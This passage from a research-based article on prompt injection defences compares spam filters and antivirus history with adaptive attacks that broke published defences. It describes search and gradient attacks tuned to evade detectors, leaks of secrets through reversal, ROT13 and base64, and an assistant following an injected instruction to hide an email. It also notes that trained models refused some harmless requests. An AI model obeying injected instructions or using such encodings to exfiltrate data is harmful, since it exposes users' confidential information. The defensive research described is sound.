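Avoiding detection may also make an attack weaker. Submissions that the detectors flagged made the assistant use the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off, since a blunt command works well on the model but is easy to spot. Some levels had no detector and instead used spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Those levels may account for part of the difference.

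Simple attacks with familiar wording are the easiest for a classifier to catch. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with templated attacks, a small text classifier cut the attack success rate to 8%. Such a classifier also needs much less compute than a language-model judge, so a company can use it to check every message.

Even an imperfect detector forces an attacker to make more attempts. Teams that beat the judge needed 506 attempts on average, though the number varied greatly. Hundreds of failed attacks on one company mailbox would be easy to notice, but an attacker may be able to practice elsewhere. The contest's winner says in a post from Microsoft's security response team, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, that a real attacker would test on their own accounts first.

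## What spam filters and antivirus software went through

Email providers and antivirus companies have spent decades trying to separate harmful input from harmless input when attackers can test a new version before sending it. Injection classifiers now face the same problem. Both industries began with lists of known bad things and still keep them, but they now also depend on other methods.

### Keyword rules and sender blocklists

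Early spam filters searched for words that their makers expected to find only in spam. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe" as examples. It says the method failed because honest senders use such words too, and because spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, pointed out at a conference covered in Computerworld's *Uh-oh* that most people understand "V i a g r a", but a simple word-blocker may miss it. Spammers also used HTML to hide suspicious words from filters, according to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006).

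In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that a simple rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. He spent about six months adding rules like this one, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they flagged more good mail.

Other blocklists listed senders instead of words, so that a receiving mail server could refuse any message from a machine known to send spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) describes how spammers responded by sending through webmail accounts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A botnet spreads the spam over so many machines that blocking any one of them stops little of it.

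Blocklists of web addresses similarly led spammers to advertise throwaway domains that redirected visitors to the real shop, and to register new ones when the old ones were listed. Many domains cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk. Of the advertised addresses that the researchers visited in 2010, 32% redirected at least once.

### Graham's statistical filter

Graham gave up writing rules and had a program work out which words distinguished spam from legitimate mail. Others had published on this approach before him, and *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) traces the first papers to 1998. But his version worked well and was easy to build, and his earlier essay made the idea popular.

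Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each pile. The program uses these counts to estimate the probability that a message containing a given word is spam. Suppose a word appears 200 times in the spam and ten times in the good mail. Graham doubles the count for good mail to make false alarms less likely, so the rates are 200/4,000 = 0.05 for spam and 20/4,000 = 0.005 for good mail. The word's probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. Words found only in spam get 0.99, words found only in good mail get 0.01, and words the program has never seen get 0.4.

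When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with both words and no other evidence, the top of the fraction is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603. The bottom is that number plus 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.9606. The result is 0.9603 / 0.9606, or 99.97%. The program treats anything above 90% as spam.

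Innocent words count just as much toward classifying a message as legitimate. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so under his rule "Lisp" gets a spam probability of 0.01. The table applies his formula to the same message with a few such words added.

| Evidence in the message | Combined probability of spam |
|---|---|
| "sex" and "sexy" | 99.97% |
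| The same, plus one word at 0.01 | 97% |
| The same, plus two words at 0.01 | 25% |
| The same, plus three words at 0.01 | 0.3% |

On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no good ones. In Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a programmer who installed POPFile reported that it was 95% accurate within a day and nearly 99% after two months.

Disguising words by misspelling them no longer helped spammers much. Once a few messages with a disguised word had been marked as spam, the disguised spelling became stronger evidence of spam than the plain word, because honest correspondents never use it. Graham also wanted each user to have a separate filter trained on that user's mail. A spammer who tuned a message to get past one filter would then not know whether it would get past another.

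But one spam message in his collection got through by luck. It offered a service for programmers, and five of its strongest words, including "perl" and "python", had a spam probability of 0.01 in his mail. Graham thought few other people's filters would have let it through. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a blog post written in response to the new filters, predicted that they would also fail, even if they were trained on each user's mail.

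### Adding good words

Spammers began deliberately adding the kind of innocent words that had got that message through by luck. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many such words a spammer has to add. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, from the same family as Graham's filter. The other was maximum entropy, which sets the weights of all the words together and blocked more spam.

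Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers already padded their mail with them. Adding very common English words helped spam get past the filter, but the spammer usually needed about a thousand or more. The best method without access to the filter was to add words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Anyone can find these words by counting how often they appear in public collections of text.

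An attacker who can send test messages and see which ones get through does much better. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes words until it has a blocked message and an accepted message that differ by a single word. It then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version also ranks the words by strength.

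The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

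The filter that blocked more ordinary spam was easier to fool after testing, because it gave some words very large weights. A test on ordinary spam would therefore have favoured the more vulnerable filter.

About 60,000 test messages is a reasonable number for a spammer who then sends ten million, and Lowd and Meek point out that even 100,000 would be. For a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts, 10,000 tests might be too many.

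They considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can find ordinary paragraphs that contain the right ones. It could give random wrong answers to confuse the spammer's tests, but the spammer can repeat each test and take the average. They found only frequent retraining effective. Before retraining, the strongest words made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy more than 99% less. After retraining on data that included examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had with no attack.

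That recovery was against words from the same lists, so it shows only that a filter can catch up with an old attack. To keep up with new ones, the filter must adapt faster than the spammer, which Lowd and Meek only "assume (and hope!)" it does. Retraining also gives the spammer some influence over the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which poisoned training data made a filter flag more legitimate mail.

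### Pictures and senders

Spammers could also put the sales pitch in a picture, which left a word-based filter with almost nothing to count. Levchenko and colleagues traced one such message, which the Grum botnet sent on 27 October 2010. Its body was an image of tablets with their prices. A filter can run text recognition on a picture, but spammers can distort the letters so that people can read them but the software can't. Brave's attack on the Comet browser did the reverse, using text that the software could read but people could barely see.

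The picture still had to link to a website, in this case a pharmacy whose domain the seller had registered only nine days earlier, and the message still came from a machine with an IP address. Mail providers therefore shifted more of their attention from the text to the sender.

It is hard to verify who sent an email because anyone can write any name and address in the "From" line. Three standards now help with this. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. With DMARC, the owner tells receivers what to do with a message when neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line.

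Spammers can register domains and authenticate their mail, but authentication reliably identifies the domain responsible for each message. A provider can therefore give that domain a reputation based on how much mail it sends and how many recipients complain. A spammer who abandons a domain to escape its bad reputation has to start again with one that has no reputation. Graham's filter already did some of this in 2002, since it counted words in message headers and so assigned a spam probability to server names too.

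### The banks behind the spam

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be hard to replace. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders to see who handled the money.

A shop needs a domain, servers and a bank that will accept its card payments. Domains and servers were cheap, and sellers could replace them quickly. Banks were harder to replace, because a new account took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. The researchers obtained payment details for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments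 to the banks involved. They expected that defenders could update a list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones.

Brand owners and card networks soon tried a related approach. A company bought its own product from an illegal shop, identified the account that took the payment, and complained to Visa or MasterCard. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by buying from 40 sales networks over two years. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. When an account closed without a complaint, the seller's next payment went through the same bank 36% of the time, compared with 11% after a complaint.

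The campaign against pirated software went furthest, because the brand owner pursued every network and each new account it opened. In early 2012 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed. (Two had in fact survived by dropping the products of the company that was complaining.)

Online pharmacies adapted better. They asked new customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, although one advertiser estimated that only about 10% of orders then went through. They also disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. About 10% of pharmacy payments had the wrong category in 2010, and close to 70% did by 2012.

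A list of bad bank accounts is still a blocklist, but it worked better than a list of domains because losing an account was much more expensive for the seller. The defender spent tens of dollars on a test purchase, while the seller lost weeks of business and in many cases more than $1 million that the bank had held back. A seller who lost a domain could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Rewording a malicious email costs even less than a new domain, so a blocklist of injection phrases is even easier to evade.

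### Signatures and Cohen's proof

Early antivirus programs searched each file for every signature on a list. A signature is a string of bytes that appears in a known virus and, ideally, in no ordinary program.

A virus can evade a scanner that looks for known text by changing that text. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives the example of a virus that always begins with the line 1234567. A scanner can refuse to run any file that starts this way, but the check fails once somebody changes the line to 123456. Cohen also sketched a virus that adds random, meaningless statements between the necessary ones each time it spreads. Virus writers later built such programs, often by encrypting most of the virus with a new key for every copy.

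Cohen asked whether some cleverer program could detect every virus without ever making a mistake. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by copying itself into them, possibly in altered form. His proof that no such detector exists takes four steps:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, C, that runs D on C itself. C infects another program if D answers "not a virus", and otherwise does nothing.
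3. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program, so D is wrong again. D therefore can't exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. An infection added to the end of a program happens only if the rest of the program finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether any program finishes.

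The proof shows that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program, but Evans stresses that it can still be right nearly all the time. Cohen claimed only that no single scheme can detect every virus. For any particular virus, there is still some scheme that can detect it.

Cohen's proof also doesn't show that a perfect injection classifier is impossible. The proof depends on C running the detector and acting on the answer, and an email by itself runs nothing. Injection classifiers have a more basic problem, because the same email can be a routine errand if the user's manager sent it and an attack if a stranger did. As with the restructuring email, the text alone may not show which it is. This doesn't arise with Cohen's viruses, because he defined a virus by what the program does, so two identical programs are either both viruses or both harmless.

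### Listing the good programs instead

In a September 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum, who had designed some of the early firewalls, wrote that a typical antivirus package had signatures for more than 75,000 viruses. He called the practice of listing everything bad "enumerating badness". By his account, industry analysts were counting between 200 and 700 new threats every month. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he thought it absurd to keep track of 75,000 bad programs when he could list the good ones and let nothing else run.

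Ranum considered this a special case of a broader mistake, which he called "default permit". If a system allows everything except known attacks, any new attack works until somebody adds it to the list, so the owner has to keep updating the list forever. He recommended the reverse, "default deny", and described a banking website where he had used it. The site's owner wanted to divert known attacks away from the server, but Ranum persuaded the owner to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert all other requests. He wrote that the site had held up well.

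He also anticipated the main objection, that a large company can't know every program it depends on. He replied that a chief technology officer with no idea what the company's technology is doing has bigger problems. That answer is fair for a bank's web server but weaker for a university or a software company, where people install and write new programs every day. Miessler, a security practitioner, liked the idea of allowing only known good programs but had "major issues" with the essay.

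Ranum complained that operating systems offered almost no support for lists of approved programs. That has changed, particularly on phones. An iPhone normally runs only programs that carry an approved cryptographic signature. In this system, called code signing, the developer or the app store signs a program and the operating system checks the signature before running it. The check confirms where the program came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is harmless. Attackers can also steal the signing keys. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, had valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

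Antivirus companies also began monitoring what programs do. A program that rewrites hundreds of documents in a minute looks suspicious regardless of its code. Cohen had considered this approach in 1984 and seen two problems. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, and harmless programs sometimes do the same things as viruses. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, fits his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself.

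Evans is more hopeful about methods that intervene while a program runs, because they don't have to predict anything. For example, the system can redirect all of a program's changes to temporary copies of the files, then delete the copies. The program then can't permanently infect anything. It also can't save any useful work, so a practical version has to permit some changes and forbid others. Sandboxes, like those in which Claude and Copilot run code, apply the same principle.

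### How far the spam comparison goes

The economics of spam greatly helped the filters that survived, because so few people respond to spam that even an imperfect filter can ruin the business. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages. If a spammer sends a million messages and a filter misses five in every 1,000, as Graham's did, 5,000 arrive. Those produce at most 0.075 sales, so the spammer has to send at least 13 million messages to make one sale.

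Suppose the same filter did equally well against injections, and an attacker sent one malicious email to each of 1,000 companies. Five emails would get through, and if the assistants that read them followed the instructions, the attacker would have confidential mail from five companies. A spam message that gets through wastes about a second of its reader's time, but a single injection that gets through may be enough for the attacker to get what they wanted.

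The two problems also call for opposite settings. Graham judged that, for most people, losing a real email is about ten times as bad as receiving spam, so he doubled the counts for good mail. A company that fears a leak would want to block more, but it would then face the false alarms that overwhelm any detector when attacks are rare.

Thousands of people receive nearly the same spam message, and many of them mark it as spam, so the filter soon has labelled examples to learn from. But someone attacking a single company can send just one email, and the victim may never find out, especially if the assistant follows an instruction not to mention the email, as happened in EchoLeak. The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was retraining, which needs examples that someone has recognised as attacks.

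AI products also lack the variety that Graham counted on when he proposed a separate filter for every person, because millions of people share the same model and classifier. Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer might have trouble getting test access to a filter, but anyone can open an account with a popular assistant and test attacks on it.

Even so, parts of this history still apply. Learned filters caught spam better than keyword lists did, and in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest the trained detectors likewise caught attacks that had no fixed wording. Filters also made spam more expensive to send, even for spammers who got past them. Authentication can stop a stranger from posing as the user's manager, but it doesn't stop an attack in a web page comment or in a passage that the manager forwards in good faith. A mass attack that sends one injection to a million inboxes would closely resemble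 spam, and the same methods should work on it.

Nearly every sale had to go through the banks, however the advertisement reached the customer. Blocking card payments wouldn't stop prompt injection, because someone who steals a password doesn't need to take payments from the public. But an attacker who wants data still needs the agent to send it somewhere, so that step may be a similar place to intervene.

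### How far the antivirus comparison goes

A file on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it, so the defender has a chance to act first. The operating system can check a signature, consult a list or start a sandbox, and if it refuses to run the file, the file stays harmless. For the same reason, an antivirus company can store millions of viruses for study.

A language model can't inspect text before the text has a chance to affect it. An email assistant has to read a message to summarise it, and reading is also how an injected instruction takes effect.

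In his later *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen argues that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs, since the same information can be either, depending on what the computer does with it. A system can be infected if it can interpret what it receives as a program, but not if its only function is to display files. Engineers create the boundary between data and programs by restricting what each piece of software may do with its input, and the boundary fails when they relax the restriction. Word documents, for instance, can contain small programs called macros, which made documents a common way to spread viruses. Since 2022, Microsoft has by default blocked macros in files from the internet.

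An email assistant is at the opposite extreme from Cohen's file display. It is valuable because it interprets whatever it receives, so its developer can't remove that ability and still have a useful product.

Ranum's arithmetic fails for the same reason when applied to text. He could list 30 good programs because he ran the same ones every day, but nobody can list the good emails that will arrive next week. An allowlist of senders is possible, but it would exclude every new customer and wouldn't screen text that a trusted sender copied from elsewhere.

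His arithmetic works much better for what an agent does than for what it reads. An assistant may read a million different emails but have only a dozen tools, such as searching the mailbox, creating a calendar entry or sending a reply. When the model calls a tool, ordinary software has to carry out the request and can block it, which creates a boundary like the one between storing a file and running it. But a list of permitted tools is only as safe as the tools on it. Fogel's attacks worked through approved commands, and an assistant that is allowed to send replies can send the wrong one.

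## Twelve defences tested against attackers who adapt

Lowd and Meek found that spammers got past filters far more easily once they could send test messages and see which ones arrived. Developers of prompt injection defences mostly did not test against that kind of attacker. They ran each defence against a fixed set of known attacks, and many reported that almost none succeeded.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored an attack to each of twelve published defences. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later presented the paper at USENIX Security 2026. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The new attacks broke all twelve, most with a success rate above 90%.

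### What the defences do

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the outside text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds a passage tuned by a program to block harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe.

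Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails, the text has probably distracted it, so the system treats the text as an attack. MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, for example, the instruction probably came from the tool results, since a summary doesn't require sending an email.

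RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model, so their results are less relevant to prompt injection than those of the other ten defences.

### How the attacks adapt

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

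Gradient search uses a model's internals to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it only against RPO.

In the reinforcement learning method, another language model writes the attacks. It gets five tries per session, and after each one it receives the defended system's reply and a score. Training then adjusts the model to write more attacks like those that scored well. Against Data Sentinel, its attacks failed at first, then a few partly succeeded and it quickly refined them.

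Search guided by a language model leaves the attacking model unchanged. A program keeps a pool of past attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a selection of them, including the most promising. A separate model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not show whether failed attempts were getting closer to success.

The fourth method was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the agent did after each attempt.

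An automated attacker can raise its score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, for example, it learned to repeat a phrase many times so that the model would echo it. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### The success rates

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks with templated attacks. The table shows seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The search attack had up to 800 attempts at each scenario, and the last column counts only the scenarios this attack broke.

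| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
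| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it stopped the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do. Many successful attacks resembled routine notes, such as a company policy requiring the assistant to log a change. A detector can't flag such notes without also flagging harmless ones. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest ran into the same problem.

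Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any details of how MELON worked. When the researchers supplied those details, the attack found injections that stayed inactive whenever the task was to write a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence tested on AgentDojo, had a reported attack success rate of 2% there, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it could with no defence.

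A scenario counts as broken in the table if any attempt worked, but a defence can still make each attempt less likely to work. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning) from 11.1% to 0.4%.

The automated attacks on filters also had access to the detector's confidence score, which real attackers may lack. The human contestants had less information, but in the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people could try each scenario, though, and the best single contestant succeeded in 75%.

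### Trained models fell too

These results don't favour training the model over filtering its input, at least as both stood in 2025. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections. This training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%. But the search attack broke 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the ordinary Llama, and the median number of attempts rose only from 14 to 37.

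Combining training with a filter helped little. Attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign behind the PIGuard filter in 64% of scenarios, and against the ordinary Llama behind the same filter in 61%. However, the combination roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, from 45 to 93.

Nasr and colleagues explain this by comparing it with image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks resisted those attacks and few others. Training gave real protection only when researchers kept producing new attacks against the model as it learned. Developers have since trained models that resist injection much better.

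Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence succeeded in 75% of scenarios, a lower rate than against Gemini with any defence except PIGuard. So the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of filter, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

The researchers left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside text, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from June 2026, proposes a protocol for testing limits on an agent's actions against adaptive attackers, and treats whether those limits would hold as an open question.

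### Eight agent defences broken earlier

Seven months before that study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates above 50% against each. They used two small open models and 100 test cases. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training.

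Their attacks added a string of tokens to the malicious instruction and improved it by gradient search. To get past a detector as well as the agent, the string had to minimise a combined loss:

L = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's tool call, and L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight α sets the balance between the two. One trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught 1% of the optimised attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other.

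Zhan and colleagues also measured how much adapting to the defence helps an attacker. Gradient search often produces gibberish, which can be caught by a perplexity filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On the Vicuna-7B agent, strings optimised with no defence in mind succeeded against this filter 24% of the time, compared with 76% for strings optimised to read more naturally.

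The attackers had full access to the models and defences, which is unrealistic for a commercial product. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defence separately, and note that a combination might be stronger.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests since then

When a model already resists a benchmark's old attacks, adding a defence can't improve the score much. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without a defence, so any defence added to that model would look almost perfect. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones, and *PIArena* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded much more often against nearly all the defences it tested.

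An attacker can adapt simply by rewording the attack. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a secret token and had it read a malicious web page. OpenAI's older GPT-4o model leaked nothing in response to ten plainly worded types of attack. Rahman and Kim then wrote five versions of the page that presented the same leak as a routine technical step. An attacker who tried three of the five at random had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. The ChatGPT product resisted similar pages in all 48 trials, but the researchers couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible.

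Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports low success rates for fixed attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and up to 50% for adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the selection accounts for part of the difference.

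An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist injection. Its developers tested the method with a published adaptive attack tool, but in most set-ups none of the tool's attempts succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The developers didn't count this as evidence of robustness, and claim protection only against fixed attacks.

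### An output check that leaked nothing

One filter did survive a long adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's system instructions. An automated attacker then chatted with it as a user would, so this was direct injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that scored best and wrote variations on them.

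The researchers counted a defence as broken when one reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leakage, the score for revealing all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input sanitisation (pattern list and classifier) | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking system instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the main instructions | 277 |
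| Output check | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not in 500 rounds |

The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the figure may be for each of the two surviving set-ups.)

Input sanitisation failed because attackers can ask for a secret in endless ways. The output check only had to look for a few known strings. It is guaranteed to find any exact copy of a listed secret in the reply, however the attacker persuaded the model to include it.

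The experiment couldn't show much beyond that, because the researchers detected leaks in nearly the same way as the filter. Their scoring program searched each reply for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words from the instructions. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The attacker also used that score to choose which messages to develop, so little steered it towards disguised leaks. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the security-testing company Swept AI, acknowledge that encoded or paraphrased secrets could evade both programs.

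They also removed the output check from the combined defences to see what it contributed. Without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack extracted an exact secret.

### Encoded secrets

Two earlier contests counted an attack as successful if the attacker learned the secret in any form. In one, described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), teams protected a six-character secret with instructions and filters. The defenders knew which string to look for, and one of the best teams also blocked several encoded versions of it. Attackers still broke all 44 defences at least once. Some had the model describe the secret one character at a time. Others used the filter to confirm a guess, because the chatbot replied differently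 when its answer contained the real secret.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Players could beat a level with an exact-match check by asking for the password in reverse. A level that combined the check with a language-model judge and stronger instructions was much harder, and only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached it beat it.

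Rahman and Kim tested encoded secrets against two checks, with 20 trials for each form. The first check looked for the exact token, and the second undid five common disguises before looking for it. The table shows how often GPT-4o leaked the token past each check. The second check wasn't written to handle ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

| Form of the secret | No check | Exact match | Match after decoding |
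|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Split by hyphens | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Split by spaces | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So the zero leaks in Deep and colleagues' experiment don't apply to encoded secrets. The second check could be extended to undo ROT13, but there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to swap the letters of the alphabet for one another. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues more generally that if the attacker and the model share a reversible way of rewriting text, the attacker can recover the original secret from the rewritten one, and a filter that doesn't know the method can't judge what the output means.

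Attackers can only use rewritings that the model is able to carry out. GPT-4o correctly produced five of the six encodings that Rahman and Kim asked it for directly, and failed every time on the sixth. This limit weakens as models improve. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that blocks any five consecutive words of the system instructions. The filter stopped nearly all attacks on the smallest model, which was poor at disguising its output, but larger models leaked more.

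### Paraphrased and unlisted secrets

Many secrets are facts or instructions that are still useful when reworded. *PSM* (2025) tested a similar five-word filter on hidden system instructions. On one set of instructions, the filter cut attack success rates from 20–42% to 1–9%. When the attacker asked for the answer in another language, the filter cut the rates only from 15–37% to 10–29%, because a translation shares few word sequences with the original.

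An exact-match filter also needs a list of secrets. A developer can list the company's access keys, but an email assistant handles thousands of private facts that nobody has listed. The assistant may also have good reason to include some of them in messages, such as the employee's address requested in Radware's restructuring email. Even when a secret is listed, the filter has to check multiple messages together to catch letter-by-letter leaks like ZombieAgent's.

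The check is still worth using for passwords and keys, since it reliably stops exact copies and takes little compute. But Deep and colleagues recommend keeping such secrets out of the prompt where possible. If a separate program holds the key and uses it for the model, the model can't reveal it in any encoding.

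## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

A check on outgoing text can block a listed password, but it can't prevent an agent from following an injected email's instructions to delete a folder or pay a false invoice. A model that ignored those instructions would do neither, however the text reached it. In the twelve-defence study, adaptive attackers defeated the trained models almost every time, but those models had been trained on fixed sets of attacks. Some commercial developers now train against attackers that improve along with the model, and the newest models are much harder to deceive.

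### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a ranking for a model to learn. The developer's system instructions come first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and web pages last. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one; otherwise, it should follow both.

The researchers made training examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and put the parts at different ranks. The correct answer was a poem that met all the conditions. For conflicts, the correct answer was whatever the model would have written without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. In a web search task, for instance, they added an injection to a page and trained the model to answer as if the injection weren't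 there. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

GPT-3.5 Turbo became more resistant to attacks after this training. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the researchers had left those out of the training examples. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

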